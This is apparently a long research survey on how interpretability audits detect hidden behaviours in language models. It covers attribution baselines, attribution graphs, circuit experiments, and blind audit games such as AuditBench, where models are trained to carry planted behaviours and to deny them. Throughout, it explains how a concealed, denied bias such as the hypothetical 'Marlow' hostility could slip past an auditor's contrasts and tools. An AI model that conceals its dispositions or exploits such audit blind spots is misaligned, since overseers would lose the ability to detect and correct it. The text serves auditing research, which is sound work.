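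Text that is too rare causes a similar problem. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what a block of neurons computes. The largest had 30 million features, which they report is too few to cover every concept the model might know. On a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and spelling, the transcoder left nearly all of the neurons' computation on the scrambled words unexplained. A hidden behaviour with an odd trigger is likely to involve text of this kind.

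A feature can also fail to fire when the property it seems to track is present. Ameisen and colleagues describe narrow features that take over cases from general ones, so that a general feature ends up covering something like American cities except New York and Los Angeles. They also wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that fired on all twelve. So an auditor who monitors a "hostile tone" feature might see no activation on Marlow prompts because a narrower feature, for complaints about rival software, fires instead.

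### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs combine sparse features with the arithmetic of gradient times input. To explain one token of output on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the substitute matches the model exactly on that prompt. They hold each attention head's pattern (which positions it reads from) at its value on the prompt, along with the model's normalisation factors. Direct effects between features are then linear, and the strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

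A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the slope of t's input with respect to a_s. This is gradient times input, with features in place of inputs, so the baseline is every feature off. The incoming connections of a feature add up to its total input, before it passes its threshold.

Ameisen and colleagues call the approach "exploratory, hypothesis-free analysis", which is a reasonable description for active features. On a Marlow prompt, the graph would list the features that pushed towards "unreliable", including those an auditor couldn't find by patching because a Marlow–Denby pair would cancel them. The default pruning then cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

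**Inactive features.** An attribution graph omits any feature with a_s = 0 because it has no connections, though its inactivity may decide the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features meaning roughly "can't answer" are suppressed when the model recognises a person's name. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about unknown ones, such as the invented "Michael Batkin", and looking for features active in at least one of the two. They expect such comparisons to be key to many future analyses.

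The Marlow model's denial could work in the same way. Suppose a user asks whether it is biased against Marlow, and a feature for admitting things would raise the logit of "Yes" by 2 per unit of activation. The question adds 4 to this feature's input, but a feature for protecting the developer adds −5. The total is −1, so the admission feature stays off, and the graph omits both it and the connection that suppressed it. If the auditor switched off the protective feature, the admission feature would rise to 4 and the logit of "Yes" by 8. Integrated gradients with the same zero baseline would find this effect, because the admission feature is still on for part of the protective feature's path from 0 to 5. Gradient times input would miss it, because it uses only the slope at the end of the path, which is zero.

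*circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for building these graphs, computes effects for "non-zero" features by default, but lets the user set any feature to any value. An auditor could switch off each active feature in turn and see which inactive features become active. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search of this kind. With about a hundred active features per token, a 50-token prompt would take some 5,000 runs, which is feasible. This search would still miss a feature that two others suppress if either alone is enough to keep it off.

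Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns when they build attribution graphs, which amounts to a baseline in which the model reads from the same places whatever happens to its features. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the answer "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally". It omits why the model attended there, which is that the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the second option but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. If a system prompt tells the model to criticise rivals, and attention heads read that line only when a rival comes up, an auditor would see the instruction's influence but not that the rival's name triggered it. Their follow-up experiments also keep attention fixed, so they would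 not expose the gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adding the result to the graphs.

**Constants and the target logit.** Connections in the graph start from features, input tokens or error terms, none of which represents a bias. A constant that the model adds on every prompt therefore either ends up inside an error term or goes unlisted, depending on the software. The graph ends at the logit of a chosen token, which also needs a baseline, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A common remedy is to subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary. This contrasts "unreliable" with the average token, and most of the difference between those two is ordinary language, since "unreliable" is an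 English adjective that fits the sentence. The hostility also contributes to the difference, but strict pruning could remove it. Subtracting the logit of "reliable" would isolate the hostility, but the auditor would have to know which two completions to compare.

When the graphs get too crowded, researchers may be tempted to bring back a contrast between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as one for "this is a math problem". As a more principled filter, they suggest studying a family of prompts and excluding the features that appear on all of them. This would make the graphs easier to read, but it would also remove any disposition that is active throughout the family.

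### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. The auditor could give it the activations from a Marlow prompt and ask what the audited model is trying to do, without needing a second prompt or a dictionary of features.

To train an oracle, researchers need many activations paired with questions whose answers they know. The easiest way to get these is to ask about the text that produced the activations, such as what language it was in, whether a statement in it was true, or what the system prompt told the model to do. For all these questions, the answer is supposed to be in the text. If fine-tuning has put hostility into the model's weights, that hostility is not in any prompt, so an oracle trained only this way has had no practice reporting it. The oracle may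 generalise anyway, and researchers can test this by auditing models with planted behaviours.

The mix of training answers is also a baseline. Ideally, an oracle's answer depends on both the activation and how common each reply was in training. Suppose 2 percent of the training answers to "Is the model concealing something?" were yes, and the Marlow activation is ten times as likely if the model is concealing something as if it isn't. The odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17 percent, so the oracle answers no. If half the training answers had been yes, the same activation would give 91 percent. An open question such as "What is the model hiding?" can lead to a false alarm instead, because the oracle never learns to reply "nothing" if every such question in training had a substantive answer. The auditor can check for this by asking the same question about activations from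 harmless prompts, but choosing those prompts means choosing another contrast.

Labels for sparse features have a related weakness, because researchers usually write them after looking at texts on which the feature fires. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found numerous mistakes. For instance, they had labeled a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. Auditors cannot check a label against every conversation about software companies, so they could easily label a feature for the developer's rivals "software companies".

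### Averaging, stating and subtracting baselines

If no single baseline is right, one can use many and average the credits. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest random baselines when there is no compelling reason to prefer one. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six ways of choosing a baseline, using four attribution methods on five tabular datasets. They replaced the top-ranked features with noise and measured how far the classifier's performance fell. No baseline was best everywhere, but those drawn from the training data generally did well. A uniformly random baseline and one as far as possible from the input often did no better than ranking the features at random. An auditor can't easily copy this test, since it requires a known task on which to score the model.

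Averaging over baselines can also hide rare contrasts. Suppose the assistant's role adds 3 to the hostility score, and the auditor averages over 1,000 baseline conversations, of which one gives the model a different role. The role's credit is 3 × 1/1,000 = 0.003, and she would overlook it. If all 1,000 share the role, its credit is exactly zero. Credits of opposite sign can also cancel. In f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at (0, 1), a baseline with x₁ = 1 gives x₁ a credit of −2, one with x₁ = −1 gives it +2, and the average is 0. Recording the largest credit each feature receives under any baseline, in either direction, avoids both problems, but it will also produce more chance results to check.

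Sarpong and Commey propose a simpler measure, a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. The third item is the baseline. They think relying on a baseline is a fault only if the researcher doesn't state it or presents the result as the one true answer. For an attribution graph on the Marlow prompt, the researcher might state that each feature's credit is relative to that feature being off, that the target is the logit of "unreliable" relative to the average logit, that attention was held fixed, and that the dictionary was trained on the company's own chat logs. Writing this takes almost no effort, and a colleague who reads it may notice that every conversation in those logs has the same system prompt.

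Stating a baseline doesn't protect against a model that reacts to that baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment in which Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real data and still get innocent-looking explanations from two popular methods. Those methods query the model on artificial inputs, where it behaves differently.

The third repair is to compute attributions for two prompts and subtract. On the linear example, gradient times input gives (0, 3) for the prompt (0, 1) and (2, 3) for the prompt (1, 1). The difference is (−2, 0), the same result integrated gradients gave with (1, 1) as the baseline. Subtraction replaces the unstated zero baseline with a second prompt that the auditor has chosen. In an attribution graph, this reveals some inactive features, because a feature that is off on the first prompt and on in the second appears in the difference with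 the sign of its attribution reversed. The "can't answer" features would appear this way in a comparison of Jordan with Batkin.

But subtracting one prompt's attributions from the other's removes whatever contributes equally to both, like the 3 that x₂ adds on each side. In attribution graphs, the subtraction can also hide a change. For example, if a feature has activation 2 and slope 1 on one prompt, and activation 1 and slope 2 on the other, its credit is 2 both times and the difference is zero, although both its activation and the attention around it changed. The auditor should therefore keep the two original lists next to the difference. If the dictionary has a feature for the assistant's role, it will be in the list for the Marlow prompt, but subtracting the list for the Denby prompt will remove it.

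## Circuit experiments that vary the counterfactual inputs

Attribution scores always depend on a baseline, but an auditor can't tell from the formulas how much her findings about a real model would change with a different baseline. Researchers can measure this by keeping the model and task fixed, changing the counterfactual inputs and comparing the circuits they find. So far they have done this on tasks where everyone knows the right answer, so they can see which parts of a known mechanism go undetected when the contrast changes.

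### The indirect-object task

Much of this work uses one task, indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like the one quoted earlier, in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct ending is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

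They traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from the repeated name. Name movers then copy the name that still gets attention. The eight backup heads described earlier belong to the same circuit.

To remove an attention head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences that contain three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". An average over ordinary task sentences, in which one name appears twice, would have kept the information about repetition that the circuit depends on.

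The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals: which name is repeated, and whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. In the original sentence, the repeated name is John and it comes second. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) labels sentences ABB when the answer comes first and BAB when it comes second. A counterfactual sentence can change either signal, change both, or remove the repetition.

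| Counterfactual sentence | Repeated name | Its place in the opening clause |
|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | John (same) | First (changed) |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary (changed) | Second (same) |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary (changed) | First (changed) |
| When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to | None | None |

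Wang and colleagues patched the heads that detect the repetition with values from sentences where the repeated name was in the other position. This reduced the model's margin by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they instead used sentences that repeated a different name in the same position, the reduction was less than 8 percent of the one from patching the S-inhibition heads. An auditor who swapped names but never changed their order would have concluded that the repetition-detecting heads hardly matter.

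The circuit also has a gap that no row of the table would reveal. Wang and colleagues wrote passages in which both names occur twice, for example by mentioning Mary's good day before John hands over the milk. On these passages, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on the ordinary task. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which doesn't happen in the task sentences or the three-name sentences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover this behavior.

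### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union must file documentation on the general logic of those systems, and a circuit is one form it could take. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same software would file compatible accounts. The study, published in August 2026, holds GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task fixed and varies seven choices:

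- the method that scores each connection
- the rule for replacing whatever the circuit leaves out
- the distribution of corrupted sentences that supplies the replacement values
- the output measure
- the threshold that decides how large the circuit is
- the prompt variant
- the random seed, which picks the prompts

Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main run. It had 18,480 combinations. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840, and in 8,279 of those no circuit passed the threshold. A short program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into one of nine standard claims, for example that the behaviour sits in late layers and involves few components. If n_c of the N analyses lead to claim c, the probability that two analyses picked at random make different claims is

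F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Mahale calls this the flip rate, and it was 73.2 percent. The most common claim placed the behaviour in early layers (41.1 percent of analyses), and the next most common placed it in late layers (28.5 percent). The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of the edges that appeared in either one.

Mahale tested how much the counterfactuals contributed by comparing only analyses that use the same corruption distribution. This lowered F from 0.732 to 0.709. Holding the output measure fixed lowered F to 0.594, the largest effect of any single choice.

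The counterfactual can still matter despite the small drop. Two analyses that share a corruption distribution differ in other choices, any of which can flip the claim. The corruption also interacts with the replacement rule, and Mahale attributes 78.8 percent of the variation in circuit size to that interaction. The range of counterfactuals was narrow, since all four distributions come from Wang and colleagues. Mahale does not list them, so it is unclear whether they match the rows of the table above.

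Much of the 73 percent comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, F is about 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of those sizes, so more than a quarter of pairs still disagree. More than half of the surviving analyses use the same output measure, because the threshold rejected most results under the other three. The study also has only one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a small open model, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

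### Circuits that differ in structure but not in function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the search method fixed and varied only how common the input tokens were in the training data. The task was to copy a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the model should produce D. The tokens came from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. An automated search went through the model's edges one at a time and deleted those where patching changed little. Running it three times per condition on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

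The circuits for rare tokens were larger, and each band's circuits contained edges that the others lacked. Other results suggest, however, that the model copies rare and common words by largely the same mechanism. Edges found in only one band also helped on the other bands, and in every model except the smallest, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. Swapping internal values between bands showed that the model represents the tokens interchangeably. The researchers call this mismatch between different circuits and a shared mechanism phantom specialisation. Repeated searches within a single band produced different circuits too, so part of the apparent specialisation is noise in the search.

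A test that finds no difference might be too weak, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after the other. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on separate groups of components, and the same tests then found differences in both structure and function. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement repeated the main result. The tests could still have missed small effects, because they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a band-specific advantage only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. They also compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed specialisation between two features inside one component.

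*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports that many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. An analyst can therefore believe that a short list of edges explains a behaviour that depends on edges left off the list.

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, varied the counterfactuals directly, in a model trained on protein sequences instead of text. Their input is a chain of amino acids in which one segment occurs twice, with one amino acid hidden in one of the copies. The model fills the gap by consulting the other copy. To break the repeat, they corrupted that other copy in four ways:

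- replacing each amino acid with the one evolution most often substitutes for it
- replacing half of them with very unlikely substitutes
- shuffling the segment
- masking it entirely

Likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits, and the other three methods mostly found the same components plus some extra ones. When Pomerants and colleagues tested a circuit found with one kind of corruption on another kind, it preserved a comparable share of the model's performance. Shuffling recovered 83.29 percent of the important neurons found with likely substitutes, but only 73.5 percent of those that respond to biological properties such as similarity between amino acids. They conclude that the counterfactual affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism. All four methods destroy the same repeat, however, so this conclusion may not extend to counterfactuals that preserve the repeat and change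 something else.

### Why the findings conflict

The studies agree that circuits can look very different. They disagree about whether different-looking circuits mean different mechanisms.

Circuits for the same task can overlap little even when the counterfactual stays the same. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, added a penalty for reusing edges to a circuit search on the indirect-object task, and set every excluded edge to zero. They found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each got every sentence right. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges in the two combined. Over 20 such searches, the set of edges common to all the circuits kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and after removing any one of the three they could still find another good circuit.

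Chen and colleagues infer that one task can have many mechanisms, each sufficient by itself. Their scores leave some doubt about whether the first two circuits are independent. A model that keeps only the edges outside the first circuit retains 93 percent of the second circuit's edges but gets only 46 percent of sentences right. Either the 96 edges shared by the two circuits matter a great deal, or the many edges in neither circuit interfere with the second.

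Since edge overlap can't settle the matter, Mahale used the measures from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to test whether the circuits behave alike. Two circuits agreed on whether the model got the answer right for 60 percent of prompts. But circuits with similar accuracy often agree by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right on a random 70 percent of prompts would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 and concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

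That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because many of the circuits perform poorly. A third of them have only ten edges, and accuracy ranged from 51 percent at the smallest sizes to 95 percent at the largest. Two inaccurate circuits could easily make unrelated errors even if each captured part of the same mechanism. The larger circuits provide some support for the conclusion, since kappa never exceeded 0.047 there either. If two accurate circuits approximated the same computation, we would expect them to fail on the same difficult sentences.

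The experiments also differ in what they varied. Changing the token frequency did not change the task or its solution, and the four protein corruptions all destroyed the same repeat, so one would expect a shared core. The corruptions in the indirect-object table remove different information. Changing the order of the names reveals the heads that track position, which changing only the names misses. Both results can correctly describe the same mechanism under different contrasts. Mahale also varied the scoring method, the replacement rule and the size threshold, so the 73 percent combines real differences between contrasts with differences produced by the tools.

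Before reporting two mechanisms, an auditor can test each circuit on the other's inputs and counterfactuals. If both still work, they may be partial descriptions of one mechanism. Even if the circuits match from the start, both may be incomplete, because contrasts that all leave the model's role unchanged would miss the same component.

### Pooling effects over many distributions

An auditor could build ten counterfactual distributions instead of one, such as one that changes the company named in the prompt, one that changes the role in the system prompt, and one that changes the language. For each component c and distribution d, she averages the effect of the patch over all the prompt pairs in d to get a score E_d(c). She then needs a rule for turning a component's ten scores into one decision. The table compares four rules on invented scores, where an effect counts as real if its size is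 at least 0.15.

| Scores on the ten distributions | Mean | Largest size | Union (real on any) | Intersection (real on all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 on all ten | 0.2 | 0.2 | Kept | Kept |
| +1.0 on one, 0 on nine | 0.1 | 1.0 | Kept | Dropped |
| +0.4 on five, −0.4 on five | 0 | 0.4 | Kept | Kept |
| 0 on all ten | 0 | 0 | Dropped | Dropped |

The mean loses the components in the two middle rows, just as averaging over attribution baselines can hide rare or opposing credits. A component could score +0.4 and −0.4 if it pushes towards "unreliable" when the model acts as the developer's assistant and away from it when the model acts for another firm. Averaging absolute scores keeps that component, but the score of a component that matters on only one distribution still shrinks tenfold. The intersection helps find the common core of a mechanism but would drop a rare one. No rule recovers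 the component in the last row, which is idle or constant on every distribution.

Researchers who pool scores usually want a circuit that reproduces ordinary behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to find the best circuits for several fixed tasks. One team merged scores from three attribution methods by their mean, weighted average, maximum and minimum, and the mean worked best. This pooled methods, not distributions. Another team noticed that some edges had positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others, and filtered them out as part of a method that got some of the best results in the competition. Both choices are good for reproducing ordinary behaviour, but an auditor would want to examine an edge whose effect changes sign with the context.

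Keeping everything that appears on any distribution has its own cost. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, or 156 components. Suppose none of them matters and the auditor's test has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. With ten distributions she should expect

156 × 10 × 0.01 ≈ 16

false hits. If she tests the 32,491 edges that Mahale counts in the same model, she should expect about 3,200. The expected number doesn't depend on whether the ten distributions overlap, although overlap would tend to concentrate the false hits on fewer components.

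She could require a hit on at least two distributions, which lowers the expected number of components kept by mistake to about 0.7 if the tests are independent. But this discards any component that responds only to a change of role. Alternatively, she could keep the chance of any false hit below 5 percent by using a threshold of 0.05/1,560, or about 0.00003, per test, but she would then need roughly twice as many prompt pairs to detect the same effect.

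A second round of testing takes far fewer model runs than the first. Testing all 156 components on one prompt pair takes 158 runs, one for the original prompt, one for the counterfactual and one for each patch. With 500 pairs in each of ten distributions, that comes to 790,000 runs. Retesting 16 hits on 500 fresh pairs each takes at most 24,000 more. If all 16 were false, about 0.16 would be expected to survive at the same 1 percent rate. Because the retest removes most false hits but can't recover components that the first round missed, the first round can use a loose threshold.

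### Searching for the worst pair

An average within one distribution can hide a rare failure, just as an average across distributions can. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore looked for the input pairs on which a published circuit does worst. They sampled 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 corrupted sentences from the indirect-object task and paired each ordinary sentence with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the ordinary sentence, set everything outside the circuit to its value from the corrupted one, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

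The divergence between the circuit's outputs and the full model's averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64, where zero would mean identical outputs. The worst case was the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", which the full model completed with "Tiffany" and the circuit with "them". A circuit for completing date ranges did much better. Its maximum divergence was 5.31, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

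uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that romantic objects kept appearing among the failures, and suggested that some components outside the circuit may wake up only when a character gives a kiss or a necklace. This would be a natural example of a mechanism that an ordinary contrast misses. The evidence for it is thin, since four of the ten worst pairs, including the very worst, involve a basketball, and the task uses only eight objects.

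Their test was also harsher than the one the circuit was designed for, because it mixed sentences with different objects and places. When they matched the pairs as in the original dataset, the average divergence fell, but the worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. On the worst matched pairs, the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name or took a name from the corrupted sentence.

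This method is useful for auditing because nobody has to guess which component is responsible. If an auditor has a circuit that accounts for the model's polite answers about software, any prompt on which the circuit and the model disagree points to something outside the circuit, but she still has to sample that prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many samples are needed to bound a high percentile of the divergence. About 1,049 independent pairs are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence. The worst 1 percent of pairs, where a rare trigger would be, remain unbounded. Later work on provable guarantees replaces the sampled maximum with a proven one, but only for small networks and small regions of input.

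A large divergence may also come from the corrupted input itself. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a circuit that fills in the parameters of a Python function, and seven of its ten worst pairs used the same corrupted input, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit often answered "file" even though the ordinary input had no such parameter. The values brought in from the corrupted input may have caused this error, in which case the test gives little evidence about what the circuit is missing.

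### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two effects. When a researcher replaces a component's value, she deletes the information it carried, which is what she wants to measure. She may also insert misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or reaches a state it never met in training. They call the second effect spoofing, and propose to reduce it by choosing the least disruptive constant. Let D be the inputs for the task, M(x) the model's output on input x, and M_a(x) its output when the component has the fixed value a. The optimal constant is

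a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_a(x), M(x)) over x in D

where L is a loss that measures how far apart two outputs are. Researchers find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's average.

The constant a* causes the smallest average loss of any replacement that ignores the input. Zero and the average are constants, so neither can do better than the best constant. A value drawn from a random other input is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is an average of their losses and can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra damage from another method must therefore come from spoofing, because a* already removes all the information the component carried about the input.

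On the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation was, for the median component, 11.1 percent of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0 percent of the loss under mean ablation. Li and Janson take this as evidence that most of the damage in older measurements was spoofing. They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared the rankings with the one from counterfactual sentences that swap in random names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. For this task, a researcher could thus get nearly the same ranking without writing counterfactuals.

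The method also changes how good the hand-built indirect-object circuit looks. With the older kinds of replacement, an automated search found circuits with fewer edges and 84 to 85 percent less loss than the hand-built one. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had only 29 percent less loss.

Optimal ablation has since had mixed results. In the competition that Arad and colleagues report, attribution patching (a fast gradient approximation of activation patching) was tested on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, where 0 means the circuit matches the model and random circuits score 0.75. It scored 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with averages and 0.03 with counterfactual inputs. On multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model, it scored 0.11 with optimal constants, 0.21 with averages and 0.07 with counterfactual inputs. The comparison favours counterfactual inputs because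 the organisers also used them to score every circuit. It also doesn't test the full method. Li and Janson use a different search that fits the constants and the circuit together, and they had argued that attribution patching can't do this. Mahale left optimal ablation out of the grid because the software did not offer it.

The choice of D can hide a component from an auditor. If a component has the same value a₀ on every input in D, then setting a = a₀ changes nothing, so the loss is zero and optimal ablation scores the component as unimportant. Suppose every conversation in the auditor's sample gives the model the role of its developer's own assistant, and one component represents that role. Zero ablation might reveal the component, because removing the role would probably disturb ordinary answers a little. Optimal ablation would set the component to the constant that represents the role,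 which is the value it already has, so the model would appear not to need it.

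## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

In the circuit experiments, researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. A blind audit tests the earlier step of finding a behaviour that the auditor doesn't yet know is there. As in the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, a red team plants a habit or aim in a model, and a blue team searches for it within set limits on time and access. The blue team's answer can be scored because the red team knows what it planted.

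If a red team trains a model to disparage Marlow and a blue team finds nothing, we know the blue team missed something, and the researchers can work out which contrast would have exposed the behaviour.

If every model in an audit game has a planted behaviour, the game measures only misses. To also measure false alarms, the red team has to include harmless models. Of the three main audits below, only the sandbagging game included them.

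### The hidden-objective game

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which a model's hidden objective was reward hacking. A model that reward-hacks aims for high scores from the process that grades its answers in training, even where the grading is flawed and users would want something else. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the objective.

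Human auditors can do a blind audit of the same model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same audit done by AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the planted objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on its first hypotheses. When an outer program ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

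Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, were key to winning. In one transcript, the agent used the interpretability tools to guess that the model recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed it by testing the model. Without such a lead, an auditor would see nothing odd until they happened to bring up drinking water.

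Semantic search works only if the auditor's query matches something in the training data. When a red team plants a behaviour by training the model on documents about it, as AuditBench does with a technique inspired by this game, an auditor can find those documents by searching for the model's own name. If the hostility to Marlow came from thousands of ordinary marketing pages, the same search would probably find nothing. The auditor would have to search for software rivals, which she has no reason to do.

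The task is much easier when the agent is told what behaviour to look for. Anthropic gave a second agent a description of a behaviour and had it write a test. In 88 percent of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The two agents worked on different tasks and models, so the gap between 13 and 88 percent only roughly indicates how much the description helps. Anthropic also developed the first agent on the game it used for testing, which may have inflated its result.

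### AuditBench

AuditBench extends the design to 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations, but others depend on the context. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

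The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations that display it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder or a stricter method, which gives 56 models (14 behaviours × 2 × 2). Without this second step, the document-trained models admitted to the behaviour on about 51 percent of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9 percent.

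An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then audits each model. It can always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one other tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must name ten candidate behaviours, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the planted one. With 16 runs per model, each configuration gets 896 runs.

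| What the agent can use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, in batches of varied prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, in batches of varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, in batches of varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
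| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. In user sampling, it has the model write the user's next message. In text completion, it has the model continue raw text with no chat format. The batch versions, which Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolded, have a second model write 20 or 100 varied prompts, then return all the results together.

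Batches of prompts raised success by 17 to 23 points, while the same techniques used one prompt at a time made no difference. This is good evidence for using wide sets of inputs, although most of the gain came from the document-trained models. On those models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs with the milder training against confession and 82.6 percent with the stricter training. Its overall average was 58.0 percent, so it must have averaged about 31 percent on the conversation-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own habit would be expected to write similar text when it continues a document. On conversation-trained models with the stricter training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

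The model that favours Anthropic's researchers closely parallels the Marlow case, because its behaviour depends on one fact about the conversation that an auditor has no reason to vary. The default agent rarely found this behaviour. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with the milder training. When the model had to write user messages, it kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies.

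None of the tools that read or alter the model's internals helped with this behaviour. The agent got its sparse autoencoder features, activation-oracle answers and logit lens readings (next-token predictions decoded from a middle layer) from a fixed list of 50 generic prompts. A mechanism that activates only for an Anthropic employee may well have been inactive on all of them.

The internal tools did better on a model that criticises proposed AI regulation. In the document-trained version with the milder training, the default agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance raised that to 8 runs, and activation oracles raised it to 14. These tools could therefore detect the topic on generic prompts, perhaps because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces. Across all 14 behaviours, the five internal tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9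 percent on document-trained models with the milder training. With the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

Honesty steering did worst. Sheshadri and colleagues took the difference between the model's activations at the last token of two versions of a text, one where the model answers a request to be honest and one where it answers a request to deceive. They added this difference to the model's activations while it answered the agent's questions. This contrast was meant to reveal what the model was hiding, but steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. The agent saw that the steered and unsteered answers differed and spent its effort on false leads.

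### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave each tool's output to a judge model that knew the planted behaviour and had to decide whether the output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on this test gave the agent little help, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

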